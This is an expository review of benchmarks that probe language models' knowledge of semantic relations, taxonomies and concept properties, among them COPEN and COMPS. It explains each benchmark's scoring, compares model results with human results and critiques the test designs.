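| Synonymy | a word with nearly the same meaning | "an answer is also known as a ___" (reply) | 3.0 |

Antonymy and synonymy are symmetric. If "reply" is a synonym of "answer", then "answer" is a synonym of "reply". The other four relations have a direction. Reversing a hypernymy pair gives a hyponymy pair, since a robin is a kind of bird but a bird is not a kind of robin. Similarly, reversing a part-to-whole pair gives a whole-to-part pair.

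Each relation had four to nine prompts, and filling them with nouns produced 10,507 sentences. The blank always came last so that Llama, which processes text from left to right, could fill it. Earlier testers sometimes chose "a" or "an" to fit the expected answer, as in "a moth is an ___", which hints at "insect". Cao and colleagues ran each sentence with both articles and combined the results, weighting them by how common each article is in English.

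The answer key came from two existing sets of word pairs, which the researchers expanded with WordNet. They accepted answers for any sense of a word, so "termination" and "conclusion" both counted as synonyms of "ending" even though they match different senses. They removed any answer that had two different relations to the same word.

The human scores come from 48 online workers, who typed up to five nouns for each sentence they were given. Four people answered each sentence, and the researchers pooled their answers and ranked them by frequency. The scores therefore measure the pooled answers of a small group, whose most common answer is probably better than a typical individual's.

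### Five scores

Soundness is top-1 accuracy, with any answer in the key counting as correct. For a relation with words $W$ and prompts $P$, where $Y_w$ is the set of accepted answers for the word $w$,

$$S=\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{w\in W}\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\mathbb{1}[\text{top answer to }(w,p)\in Y_w]$$

Completeness measures how many of the accepted answers the model finds. If a word has five accepted synonyms, completeness is the share of those five that appear among the model's first five answers. It is averaged in the same way.

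Symmetry applies only to antonyms and synonyms. A pair passes on a prompt if the model ranks each word among its top five answers when prompted with the other. Suppose a model ranks "question" second as a completion of "an answer is the opposite of a", but ranks "answer" seventh as a completion of "a question is the opposite of a". The pair scores 0 on that prompt because "answer" is outside the top five. If the pair passes on six of the nine antonym prompts, its symmetry score is 6/9, or 0.67.

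Prototypicality scores compare a model's ranking of answers with the human ranking. Half the score is for having the same top answer. For the other half, the number of edits needed to turn one list into the other is divided by twice the list's length, and the result is subtracted from 1. A substitution counts as two edits. Hyponymy and meronymy have no prototypicality score because people hardly favoured any answers over others.

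Distinguishability measures how well a model distinguishes one relation from another. Suppose one model completes "a wall is a part of a ___" with "building, house, arch, partition" and a second completes it with "building, arch, partition, house". Both put a correct whole first, so they get the same soundness score. But the second model ranks "arch", which the key lists as a part of a wall, above "house". The distinguishability score is the average rank of words from the wrong relation minus the average rank of correct words, with ranks divided by the length of the list. For wholes against parts, the first model gets 0.75 − 0.375 = 0.375 and the second gets 0.5 − 0.625 = −0.125. Cao and colleagues average these differences over words and prompts and replace a negative average with zero.

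Six relations give 30 ordered pairs of an intended relation and a wrong one. To summarise them, the researchers count how many pairs score above a threshold $p$ and take the area under that curve. Since every score $D$ lies between 0 and 1, the area is just the sum of the scores:

$$\int_0^1 \#\{(r,s):D(r,s)>p\}\,dp=\sum_{r\neq s}D(r,s)$$

### Models against people

People's soundness was 90% for antonyms and between 54% and 75% for the other relations. The best model, the smaller Llama with 8 billion parameters, reached 57% for antonyms. On the other relations, the best models scored around 30%, usually less than half the human figure. Symmetry was also highest for antonyms, at 0.67 for the larger Llama and 0.88 for people. For synonyms, the scores were 0.34 and 0.65.

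The distinguishability total, a sum of scores over 30 pairs, was 21.3 for people and between 7.5 and 12.3 for the models. That is an average of 0.71 per pair for people and at most 0.41 for a model. The gap is large, but the total does not show how many pairs a model fails on. Cao and colleagues misleadingly read it as the number of pairs an agent can tell apart, so that the best model manages about a third of the 30.

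BERT and RoBERTa tended to give antonyms whatever relation was being tested. After "an answer is similar to a", people wrote "response", "reply" and "solution", while five of the six models ranked "question" first. This example is weaker evidence of error than it seems, since "similar to" does not strictly call for a synonym (a wolf is similar to a dog). Llama was less prone to antonyms, but when prompted for a more specific term, it often ranked synonyms or more general terms too high.

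Llama beat the masked models at finding general terms, wholes, antonyms and synonyms. At finding specific terms and parts, its best soundness was 10 and 12 points below theirs, even though it was more than twenty times larger. Cao and colleagues connect this to the "reversal curse", the finding that left-to-right models which learn "A is B" often can't answer with A when given B. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) found a similar bias in the internal vectors of Llama 3.1 and two older models, which represented hypernymy better than hyponymy. Cao and colleagues also conclude that seeing context on both sides is crucial for finding specific terms and parts, but this is hard to test with sentences that have nothing after the blank.

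### Why opposites are easiest

Opposites often appear together, in phrases like "day or night". Cao, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025), in *On the Distinctive Co-occurrence Characteristics of Antonymy*, measured this in 17.7 million English sentences. Their score rises the further two words' co-occurrence in sentences departs from chance. It averaged 11,144 for antonymous nouns, 1,819 for parts and wholes, 628 for synonyms and 406 for is-a pairs. Two extreme pairs, "man"/"woman" and "child"/"parent", inflate the antonym average, but antonyms also scored higher across the rest of the distribution. They also appeared closer together, 15 words apart on average against 22 to 26 for the other related nouns.

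A model could therefore learn "question" as a companion of "answer" without learning that the two are opposites. The masked models' tendency to give antonyms when asked for something else supports this explanation. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) also supports it. The study trained classifiers on models' internal vectors and found that the vectors reflected the properties of directional relations moderately well and those of symmetric relations less well. If the vectors represent antonymy, a symmetric relation, comparatively poorly, good answers to antonym prompts may depend heavily on remembered pairs.

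Still, people also found antonyms easiest, and all four participants agreed on a single word more often for antonyms than for any other relation. A word usually has one obvious opposite, while a building has dozens of parts. The models probably do better on antonyms partly because those questions have a clearer answer.

### What the gap with people measures

People and models did slightly different tasks. The participants knew to write nouns, but the models had no such instruction and could put any token in the blank. Llama's top three answers to "an answer is similar to a" included "in" for the smaller version and "but" for the larger. Such answers count as failures to name a synonym, but they seem more likely to show that the model didn't recognise the prompt as a test question. The missing full stop may also have affected BERT's answers, as it did on one of Ettinger's tests.

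The answer key also omits many reasonable answers. "University" is not on its list of wholes for "professor", though people and all six models gave it on six of the seven prompts. *Misalignment of Semantic Relation Knowledge between WordNet and Human Intuition* (Cao, Teufel and colleagues, 2024) compared people's answers with WordNet and found that it had no direct link for more than 60% of the word pairs. A single pair can also have two correct labels. In one of the paper's examples, "day" is the opposite of "night" when it means daylight, but includes the night when it means 24 hours.

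A faulty answer key lowers the human score too, so it can explain the gap only if it lowers the models' scores more. It may do so, because the models' unlisted answers were rarely the same as people's, and Cao and colleagues did not check by hand how many were true. For some prompts, the key is certain to omit many true answers. Nearly any noun, for example, correctly completes "if something is a question, then it can not also be a ___".

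The choice of prompts matters more. The published scores average over all the prompts for a relation, but the researchers also list each model's soundness with its best one:

| Relation | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | 34% | 47% | 42% | 46% |
| Hyponymy | 29% | 39% | 30% | 31% |
| Holonymy | 36% | 33% | 39% | 45% |
| Meronymy | 22% | 33% | 8% | 19% |
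| Antonymy | 65% | 60% | 86% | 84% |
| Synonymy | 14% | 27% | 55% | 65% |

With its best prompt, the smaller Llama comes within 4 points of people's 90% on antonyms, instead of trailing by 33. The larger Llama reaches 65% on synonyms, within the range of human scores for relations other than antonymy. Its best symmetry scores, 0.92 for antonyms and 0.66 for synonyms, are slightly above the human averages. This comparison favors the models because it uses their best prompt but averages people's scores over all prompts. Still, it shows that most of the apparent ignorance about opposites came from trouble with the wording of particular prompts.

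The best wordings also differ by model type. Llama did best on antonyms with "the word … has an opposite meaning of the word ___", while both BERT models did best with "it is not likely to be both a … and a ___". Four of the nine antonym prompts refer explicitly to words, as Llama's best prompt does, and a different mix would have changed the gap between the model types. For meronymy, the highest score with any prompt is only 33%, so there is a stronger case that these models lack the knowledge or cannot easily access it.

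### Two conditions at once

Giving the model a few options to choose from avoids the problem of several valid answers. *oLMpics* (Talmor, Elazar and colleagues, 2019) used this format in eight tests of BERT and RoBERTa, two of which required combining facts about concepts. In property conjunction, the model had to choose the concept with two given properties. For "What is usually located at hand and used for writing?", the answer is "pen" and the other options include "spoon" and "computer". The researchers built the questions from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, and chose wrong options that had only one of the two properties. In taxonomy conjunction, the model had to find a category shared by two concepts, as in "A ferry and a floatplane are both a type of ___", with the options "vehicle", "airplane" and "boat".

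Without training on the task, the models scored between 45% and 53% on shared categories, where guessing gives 33% and two of the researchers averaged 85%. Training on examples raised the best score only to 59%. A typical error was to say that a crow and a horse are both types of bird. When a wrong option was closer to one of the two concepts in the taxonomy, the models chose it 80% of the time. "Bird" would be a correct answer for "crow" in Cao and colleagues' hypernymy prompts, so a model can pass that test using a stored link between the two words and still get this question wrong by relying on the same link and ignoring the horse.

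Property conjunction looked better, with top scores of 57% to 87%, but only after the researchers trained the whole model on such questions. To find out how much of this performance came from understanding the question, they replaced key words with nonsense, as in "What is located at hand blah used for writing?", and trained the models again. If a model learns the task as well from the altered text, its score is not evidence that it understood the original words. Accuracy, averaged over different amounts of training with more weight on the smaller amounts, fell by at most 2 points. A second control removed everything except the concepts or properties and lowered accuracy by at most 5 points.

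So the models hardly needed the word "and". A person wouldn't need it either, since two descriptions side by side are normally taken to apply to the same thing. The researchers also replaced "and" with "but not", which makes the option with only the first property correct. Scores rose to between 79% and 96%, but again after training, and damaging the wording again made little difference. Talmor and colleagues concluded that the models had some ability to combine properties, but that it was unclear how much of it they had before the training. Like Petroni and colleagues, they warned that a model may fail because of the phrasing.

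### Newer models and the direction of a relation

Cao and colleagues' symmetry score covers only symmetric relations, so it could not catch a model treating is-a as if it worked both ways. In *Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs*, Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka (2026) tested 17 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6, for this error. Each model read two dictionary definitions, without the words they define, and chose one of five labels for the relation between them. It then did the same with the definitions in reverse order. The model got credit only if both labels were right, for instance "hypernymy" one way and "hyponymy" the other.

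On average, the models labelled both directions correctly for 50% of the antonym pairs, 22% of the is-a pairs and 3% of the part-whole pairs. They got exactly one direction right for another 39% of the is-a pairs, and in about two-thirds of those cases they gave both directions the same label, as if is-a were symmetric. The better models did well on some relations. GPT-5.6 Luna had an F-score of 0.72 on both antonymy and is-a, but 0.01 on part-whole, where a small classifier trained on the definitions reached 0.31.

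The definitions leave out the words themselves, so memorized pairs like "question" and "answer" can't fully explain the result for antonyms. The researchers suggest that definitions of opposites are alike except on one point, which makes the relation easy to spot. It also makes models prone to label other pairs as antonyms. When models gave a consistent but wrong answer for an is-a pair, that answer was antonymy about half the time. This tendency helps them on the 78 pairs that are antonyms.

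The part-whole result is too low to take as a measure of what GPT-5.6 knows about parts and wholes, such as walls and buildings. The models had to recognise both concepts from their definitions and answer with a single digit, without reasoning first, and nobody measured how well people do under those conditions. The format seems to interfere with the models' answers. Adding five solved examples to the prompt should have made the task clearer, but it lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's average F-score from 0.48 to 0.33.

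## Instances, properties and levels of generality: the COPEN benchmark

COPEN, which Peng and colleagues released in 2022, includes questions about individuals such as Dolly or Inter Milan, whereas the tests described so far cover only how words or concepts relate to one another. Its roughly 24,000 items form three tasks: choosing the individual that is the same kind of thing as a given one, judging whether a statement about a concept is true, and deciding how specific a concept a sentence supports.

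### The taxonomy and the scores

Peng and colleagues started from DBpedia, a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia, and kept the concepts with at least five instances. They matched each concept by hand to Wikidata, whose links supplied more concepts and about 45 million individuals. After removing some unusual concepts, they had 446 left, in a tree with 23 top-level concepts such as PLACE, DISEASE and EVENT.

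The tree is the answer key, so its oddities matter. DBpedia treats PERSON as a kind of ANIMAL, which Peng and colleagues considered reasonable but inconvenient, so they made PERSON a separate top-level concept. Animals are under the top-level concept SPECIES. Taken literally, this makes Dolly a species, which confuses instance-of with is-a.

The researchers tested the small "base" versions of six models, all now obsolete: BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, GPT-Neo, BART and T5. In the zero-shot condition, the models had no training on the tasks. The researchers put each option into a sentence template and took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. In the fine-tuning condition, they first trained the whole model on other COPEN items.

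| Task | Chance | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of thing | 4.8% | 7.9–20.3% | 18.3–27.9% | 79.5% |
| Single property statements | 50.0% | 48.7–55.9% | 68.1–72.5% | 91.4% |
| Whole chains of concepts | 7.2% | 14.7–22.5% | 16.7–23.2% | 91.2% |
| Level supported by a sentence | 27.7% | 31.4–42.3% | 47.4–54.2% | 85.6% |

Peng and colleagues took two precautions that kept these scores lower. They left out items in which the question and answer share a word, such as "Stanford University" and "University of California". BERT's zero-shot score on the first task was 68.9% on a set of such items and 20.3% on the items they kept. They also took the training and test items from different top-level concepts. When they mixed the concepts, BERT's fine-tuned score on the same task rose from 27.3% to 63.4%, so a mixed split would have made knowledge BERT picked up from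 the training items look like knowledge it already had.

The researchers could score a template by the probability of the whole sentence or of one part of it. They reported whichever did best for each model, which works in the models' favour. For BERT on the first task, the options gave 20.3%, 11.3% and 7.5%.

### Inter Milan and the Pohang Steelers

In one item from the first task, the given name is Inter Milan, an Italian football club, and the options include Milan, Milan Fashion Week and the Pohang Steelers. The correct answer is the Pohang Steelers, because they are also a football club, even though Inter Milan appears in text far more often alongside Milan.

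Peng and colleagues deliberately made word association misleading. They used GloVe, the word-vector method that did surprisingly well on the robin sentences, to measure association. For each given name, they drew five possible answers and kept the one least associated with the name. They then drew distractors at random, keeping every one that was more strongly associated with the name than the answer was, and only one in five of the others.

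A model that always chose the most associated name would therefore almost never be right, scoring below the 4.8% expected from guessing. GPT-2 scored 2.9% under one of the scoring options. BERT scored 20.3%, which is fairly good evidence that it was using something besides association. But the score doesn't measure how often BERT recognises two football clubs as the same kind of thing, because many pairs of clubs appear together in text and the selection left few of those pairs in the items.

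Five of the 20 distractors in each item came from a neighbouring concept, such as birds when the given name was a mammal. The rest came from distant concepts such as COUNTRY. The models ranked the neighbouring distractors higher, with a mean reciprocal rank of 21% to 25%, against 16% to 17% for the distant ones. A random order would give about 17% for both. Peng and colleagues conclude that models distinguish broad concepts better than narrow ones. That may be right, but the gap is small, and association could also produce it, since texts about mammals often mention birds.

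Some items also require rather obscure knowledge. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *KoLA*, a broader test of chat models that reuses COPEN, print one that gives the name Botryosphaeria stevensii. The options include the Gros Michel banana, the Gangotri Glacier and djon djon. The answer is djon djon, a mushroom used in Haitian cooking, because both are fungi. Someone who understands what a fungus is could fail this item by not recognising either name.

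### Milk, monuments and chains of concepts

For the second task, Peng and colleagues took true statements such as "Mammals raise their young on milk" from a collection of general statements found in text. They created false ones by replacing the concept with another. Yu and colleagues print one of the results, "Specieses have a cellulose wall and other polysaccharides." Because a swapped statement can happen to be true, four annotators checked each one, while one annotator checked each of the others.

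The human score of 91.4% comes only from the swapped statements, which make up about 45% of the test. It compares each annotator with the majority of the other three, so it measures agreement among people more than their accuracy on the models' test. But this hardly affects the zero-shot comparison, because the models scored so much lower. Only T5 did noticeably better than guessing, and its largest version, with 11 billion parameters, scored no more than 49.9%.

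Chain scoring tests a model on one property across several linked concepts, such as HORSE → MAMMAL → ANIMAL. Raising young on milk is true of horses and mammals but not of animals in general, and a model passes the chain only if it judges all three correctly. Peng and colleagues use this to test property inheritance, which they call the transitivity of properties. A model that had stored the statement about mammals as an isolated fact might get the one about horses wrong.

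The zero-shot models passed up to 22.5% of the 102 chains, three times the rate expected from guessing. BERT did best, and Peng and colleagues suggest that it may understand transitivity better than T5. But BERT judged only 49.4% of single statements correctly, about the rate expected by chance, so its result on chains may show consistency without any knowledge of the properties. A model that gives the same answer to similar sentences can score at chance on single statements and above chance on chains. For example, if it calls a property true of horses, mammals and animals, it passes that chain whenever the property holds at all three levels.

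After fine-tuning, the models did know something about single statements, so their chain scores are more informative. If a model gets each statement right with probability $a$, and its errors are unrelated, it passes a chain of $n$ concepts with probability

$$P(\text{pass})=a^{n}$$

Guessing, with $a=0.5$, passes 7.2% of the chains, so $n$ is about 3.8. For BERT, whose fine-tuned accuracy is 68.1%, the formula predicts that it passes 23% of the chains, and it passed 23.2%. For T5 the formula predicts 29%, but it passed 18.0%. For people, whose accuracy is 91.4%, the formula predicts 71%, but they passed 91.2%.

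This calculation is rough, because chains vary in length and their statements may be harder or easier than average, but it supports Peng and colleagues' view that the models recalled separate facts without organising them. Someone who uses the hierarchy will tend to get a whole chain right or wrong together, and so will pass more chains than they would if their errors were unrelated. People's results showed this pattern, but these models' results did not.

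Most of the fine-tuned models' errors were false statements accepted as true, with shares ranging from 52.5% for GPT-Neo to 78.0% for BERT. Peng and colleagues call these errors conceptual hallucination and suspect that word co-occurrence causes them. Their example is "Monuments are used for decoration". Wikipedia's article on a Chinese temple mentions the World Monuments Watch and the preservation of painted decoration. A model trained on that passage might link monuments with decoration, although the passage doesn't say that monuments are decorative.

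To test this, they searched Wikipedia for the document that best matched each false statement. They scored the match with BM25, a search-engine formula that gives a higher score when a document contains more of the query's words, especially rare ones. The models accepted false statements more often when the score was higher. A general tendency to answer "true" could explain why false acceptances were common, but not why they increased with word overlap.

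The evidence is a correlation, though, and co-occurrence is not the only possible explanation. False statements whose words appear together in an article are probably also more plausible. For example, a person might hesitate over "Monuments are used for decoration" because some monuments are decorative. A stronger test would compare false statements that people find equally plausible but that differ in how often their words occur together.

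### What the sentence about Dolly supports

The third task gives a sentence about an individual and asks which concept the sentence supports. For "Dolly is running on the grassland", the options are HORSE, MAMMAL and ANIMAL, and the answer is ANIMAL, because birds and lizards also run. Some individuals belong to several chains of concepts. Jimmy Carter was a politician, a writer and a businessman, and the answer for a sentence about a nomination to a court is POLITICIAN.

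Peng and colleagues also tested each model without the sentence. In 59% to 77% of the zero-shot errors, the model gave the same wrong answer with the sentence as without it. For individuals with more than one chain, 71% of BERT's errors were at the wrong level of the right chain, such as MAMMAL for Dolly, and 29% were in the wrong chain, such as BUSINESSPERSON for Carter. In the other models, wrong levels accounted for 68% to 88.5% of these errors. Peng and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on what they have memorized about individuals, and that choosing the right level is harder for them than choosing the right chain.

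The comparison with and without the sentence is a good way to separate memory from reading, but the remembered answer may not be a mistake. Dolly is a mammal regardless of what the sentence says she is doing, and somebody who read it and was asked what Dolly is would probably say "a sheep". The task relies on the convention that an answer should be no more specific than the sentence justifies. Annotators learned this convention in training, whereas the zero-shot models had only a template to complete, which gave little indication of it. Learning the convention may explain part of the improvement from 31–42% to 47–54% with fine-tuning.

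Even under the convention, "animal" is the best of the three options rather than the only right answer. A child can also run on grassland, and COPEN's tree does not class people as animals, so only the list of options rules out a child.

A more troubling item from Yu and colleagues gives a sentence reporting that a stock car driver won a pole, the first starting position, at Winchester Speedway. The ten options include both RACETRACK and RACECOURSE, and the listed answer is RACECOURSE, a word that English speakers mostly use for horse racing. A model that chose RACETRACK would have understood the sentence at least as well as the annotators. The trained annotators each agreed with the majority of the others 85.6% of the time.

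### Recalling a class and reasoning with it

In *Do PLMs Know and Understand Ontological Knowledge?*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) asked models to name concepts, whereas COPEN's similarity task never asks a model to name, for example, the concept that two football clubs share. Versions of BERT and RoBERTa completed "Lionel Messi is a ___" and "Person is a ___" by ranking the names of all 783 classes in DBpedia. Any class in the right chain, from specific to general, counted as correct, so the models did not have to guess which level the researchers wanted.

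With a handwritten template, the base version of BERT that ignores capital letters put a correct class first for 21.2% of the individuals and 15.1% of the classes. A baseline that always gives the most common answers got 15.4% and 8.1%. Wu and colleagues then replaced the words "is a" with three vectors that they trained on ten examples. This raised the score to 37.9% for classes but only to 24.8% for individuals. As with the robin sentences, the wording caused a large part of the low scores on is-a, although training on examples can also teach a model what sort of answer to give.

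They used two versions of mean reciprocal rank. The usual one looks at the best-ranked correct class. The other uses the average rank of all the correct classes, and so rewards a model for finding the whole chain:

$$\mathrm{MRR}_a=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{\text{average rank of the correct classes for item }i}$$

For individuals, the best score was 36.0% on the usual measure but 3.1% on the second. A model would score 3.1% if the average rank of the correct classes were about 32nd for every individual. For classes, the best scores were 46.4% and 13.3%. The models often ranked one correct class near the top and the rest of the chain far down the list. This is consistent with the failure on COPEN's chains, but here a habit of giving the same answer to similar statements can't explain the result.

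Wu and colleagues also tested whether the models could reason with a link. A typical prompt is "[X] is a person. Person is an animal. Therefore, [X] is a particular ___." [X] is a made-up vector that serves as a nonce word. The researchers either stated each premise in the prompt or left it out. When they left a premise out, they separated cases in which the model seemed to know it from cases in which it didn't.

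BERT and RoBERTa did much better when the prompt included "Person is an animal". But this sentence contains the answer, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the models might just be repeating a word from the prompt. Two other results suggest the same. Adding the remaining premise, "[X] is a person", lowered the scores when the answer was already in the prompt, though it should have helped a model that was reasoning. For a rule about relations between properties, BERT's scores were 23% to 49% lower when the premise paraphrased the answer instead of containing it.

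The models also did better when the prompt omitted a link from the better half of their results on the recall test than when it omitted one from the worse half. Wu and colleagues treat the links in the better half as known, and take the difference as evidence that the models used stored knowledge to draw conclusions. However, that half probably contains many common classes, such as ANIMAL, which a model might produce for an unknown X without any reasoning.

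Their multiple-choice test of ChatGPT (the 2023 version, GPT-3.5-turbo), with 20 options per question, gave a clearer result. When the prompt gave X's class but not the class above it, the model chose the higher class 91.9% of the time if it had correctly identified that class earlier, and 19.0% of the time if it hadn't. Success depended on the stored link between the two classes, as expected if the model was applying it to a new individual. Association remains a possible explanation, as it was for the wug that is a robin, because "person" is still in the prompt. The 19 wrong options were also random classes, which are much easier to reject than COPEN's distractors.

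### Chat models and more recent tests

In 2023, Yu and colleagues gave chat models 100 items from each COPEN task, with up to five solved examples in the prompt. The table compares some of their results with the best zero-shot scores that Peng and colleagues found for the largest T5 model.

| | Same kind of thing | Property statements | Level in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 11 billion parameters | 24.8% | 49.9% | 41.3% |
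| FLAN-T5, 11 billion parameters | 39% | 75% | 55% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 21% | 79% | 57% |
| GPT-4 | 45% | 77% | 59% |
| People | 79.5% | 91.4% | 85.6% |

FLAN-T5 is an instruction-tuned version of T5 with the same number of parameters. It scored 25 points higher than T5 on property statements, which suggests that T5 had stored much more about concepts than its zero-shot score showed. However, the solved examples also helped, and the instruction tuning may have added some knowledge.

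With 100 items, a difference of a few points means nothing, so the chat models in the table are effectively tied on the last two tasks. Models as different as FLAN-T5 and GPT-4 all scored 75% to 79% on properties and 55% to 59% on levels, which is a little suspicious. They may have shared gaps in knowledge, but items like the one about Winchester Speedway would also lower every model's score. The similarity task separated the models better, and GPT-4's 45% on it was far below the human score.

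*OntoURL* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tests the same abilities with questions drawn from 40 taxonomies that experts had built for fields such as biology, law and finance. Open models, most of them from 2024, chose the stated class of an individual correctly 81% to 93% of the time. They scored 53% to 78% when the class had to be inferred from several links. The best model, Qwen2.5-72B, dropped from 92.6% to 77.5%. The gap between recalling a class and inferring one was therefore smaller than for the BERT models, but it remained. Some of it may come from the answer options, since those marked wrong could include more general classes that are also true of the individual.

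Results vary greatly between taxonomies. When Bakker and Di Scala (2025), in *Ontology Learning with LLMs*, asked twelve models to identify subclass links, the score was 0.64 for a taxonomy about people and their connections and 0.22 for one about music. The experts who built the music taxonomy may have divided up the subject in ways that are harder to guess, since a difference in knowledge can hardly explain so large a gap.

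Fine distinctions remain harder than broad ones for newer models. *Padārtha* (2026) tested models on finding names in classical Sanskrit texts and assigning each a type, which is close to COPEN's third task. For names in the benchmark's training data, Google's Gemini 3 Flash found and correctly typed 86% with broad types and 76% with narrow ones. For names not in the training data, the figures were 67% and 56%. In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026), models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered questions about photographs of birds and other organisms. Every model's accuracy fell as the categories became narrower, and the models struggled to tell closely related species apart. However, a model may know how two species differ and still fail to recognize the difference in a photograph.

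Later work still faces the question of which level of generality counts as right. *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (2026) had a model name the cars and aircraft in photographs in its own words. Almost 75% of its answers were too generic by the answer key, which required details such as a car's make, model and year. Some generic answers remained even when the researchers took the best of 64 attempts, so the model probably lacked some of the specific knowledge. But "a car" is still a true description of a photographed car. The test marks it wrong for being too general, while COPEN marks "a mammal", which is also true of Dolly, wrong for being too specific.

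## Can a wug fly? Minimal pairs and invented concepts

Mammals raise their young on milk, and so do horses, but a model that judges both statements true may simply have read both. COPEN's chains can't rule this out, because all their concepts are real. In COMPS, Misra and colleagues therefore added questions about invented creatures. The models did as well on a single invented creature as on real animals. When a second invented creature came between the first one and the question, the models did no better than guessing.

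### Choosing the wrong animal

A blank can have many good endings. Misra and colleagues avoid this problem by using minimal pairs, which give the model the whole property, such as "has striped patterns", once with a concept that has it and once with a concept that lacks it. Each pair tests the property against only one alternative, so every property needs several pairs. But researchers can set the difficulty by choosing the alternative. Judging that a bear is likelier to breathe than a bottle takes much less knowledge than picking the walrus over the shark as the mammal.

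The facts came from the extended CSLB norms, which cover 521 concepts and 3,645 properties. For each property, the researchers took up to ten concepts that have it and matched each with four that don't. Three were the most similar concepts, each by a different measure, and the fourth was random. The table shows their choices for ZEBRA and "has striped patterns".

| Basis for the choice | What counts as similar | Wrong concept | Similarity |
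|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy | closeness in the WordNet hierarchy | HORSE | 0.88 |
| Shared properties | properties both have, as a share of those either has | DEER | 0.63 |
| Co-occurrence | closeness of the words' GloVe vectors | GIRAFFE | 0.75 |
| Random | nothing | BAT | none |

This produced 49,280 pairs, or four for each of 12,320 combinations of a concept and a property. A model gets a pair right if it gives the property phrase a higher probability after the right concept than after the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%.

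The 22 models, all now obsolete, date from 2018 to 2021 and include BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters that was the largest of them. They averaged 68.4%, but did much better when the wrong concept was random than when it was similar to the right one. Even the weakest model scored 71% against random concepts, while the best score against similar ones was GPT-J's 76%. The kind of similarity made little difference. *XCOMPS* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 2024, which scored high only against random concepts on a version of the pairs in 17 languages.

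A stricter score gives credit only if the model prefers the right concept to all four wrong ones. GPT-J did best, with 53%. Misra and colleagues put the chance level at 6.25%, the probability of guessing right four times in a row. This seems too low, because all four comparisons use the same true sentence, such as "A robin can fly". A model that scored this sentence and the four false ones at random would rank the true one highest 20% of the time. GPT-J's 53% is still far above that.

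The models did best on properties that name a category, such as "is a mammal". The highest score on all four comparisons was 71% for these properties, 57% for functions, 50% for visible features, 48% for encyclopedic facts such as "is warm blooded", and 43% for sounds and other nonvisual perceptual features. Misra and colleagues connect the weaker results on perceptual properties to reporting bias, writers' tendency to leave out what readers can see for themselves.

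### One wug

The invented creatures appear only in the items about animals, which cover 152 concepts and 13,888 pairs. Each item now has two sentences:

- A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly.
- A wug is a penguin. Therefore, a wug can fly.

The score again compares the probability of "can fly." after each beginning. A model can't pass by memorizing the phrase "a robin can fly", since it no longer occurs. The researchers rotated four invented words ("wug", "dax", "blicket" and "fep") so that the quirks of any one word would not decide the result.

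The models averaged 68.9% on the wug pairs, slightly more than their 67.1% on the same pairs with real animals. But they got partly different pairs right in the two versions, so the similar averages don't show that the wug inherited almost everything a model knew about real animals. When a model got the real animals wrong, it still got the wug version right 41.3% of the time. Such a model might give flying a higher probability for penguins than for robins, yet a higher probability for a wug that is a robin than for a wug that is a penguin.

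If a model passes its beliefs down to the wug, it should pass down its mistakes too. These correct answers therefore can't be inherited from the preference the model had just shown, and Misra and colleagues take them as a sign that the models rely on heuristics. This may be a little harsh, because the models could have encoded the fact all along and produced it only with the longer prompt, just as BERT identified a gannet as a bird only when the prompt mentioned other animals first. Some of the original errors must also have been near ties, which any change of wording could reverse.

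The published averages allow a rough estimate of how the models did on the other pairs, where they had been right about the real animals. If $x$ is their accuracy on those pairs, then

$$0.671x+0.329\times0.413=0.689$$

which makes $x$ about 82%. The models were therefore about twice as likely to be right about the wug when they had been right about the robin. What they knew about real animals clearly affected their answers. But the word "robin" is still in the prompt, so association could explain this too.

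### A wug and a dax

The hardest items introduce two creatures and then attribute the property to one of them. For example, the model reads "A wug is a robin" and "A dax is a penguin", followed by either "Therefore, a wug can fly" or "Therefore, a dax can fly". Both texts contain "robin", so the model can't choose between them just by associating "robin" with "fly". *WUGNECTIVES* (2025), a later test of what models infer from words that connect sentences, also uses pairs of invented words and describes the second word as a way to create a choice that co-occurrence alone can't settle.

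The penguin sentence is the distractor, and its position affected the results. In half of these items it comes first, so the robin sentence is next to the conclusion. In the other half, as in the example above, it comes between the robin sentence and the conclusion. Misra and colleagues give GPT-J's log-probabilities for one set of matched items, in which the property is "has hooves", the right animal is a horse and the wrong one is a dog.

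| Version | Score for the true conclusion | Score for the false conclusion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A horse has hooves" or "A dog has hooves" | −3.829 | −4.963 | +1.134 |
| One creature, which is a horse or a dog | −2.153 | −3.392 | +1.239 |
| Two creatures, dog sentence first | −2.919 | −2.895 | −0.024 |
| Two creatures, dog sentence in between | −3.616 | −3.092 | −0.524 |

GPT-J gets the first two right and the last two wrong. With the dog sentence first, it has almost no preference, but the scoring counts this as a full error. With the dog sentence in between, it clearly prefers to attribute hooves to the creature that is a dog.

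The averages over all 22 models decline similarly. The last column of the next table repeats the estimate made above for single wugs, so its figures are approximate.

| Version | All pairs | Pairs where the model was wrong about the real animals | Pairs where it was right about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One creature | 68.9% | 41.3% | about 82% |
| Two creatures, distractor first | 59.2% | 55.6% | about 61% |
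| Two creatures, distractor in between | 47.2% | 42.8% | about 49% |

Being right about the real animals adds about 41 points when there is one invented creature, but only 5 to 7 when there are two. The models still had knowledge of which animals fly or have hooves, but it had almost no effect on which invented creature they chose. The distractor items therefore seem to measure mainly whether a model can keep track of which name goes with which animal. Applying a concept to something new requires this ability, but it is different from knowing about the concept.

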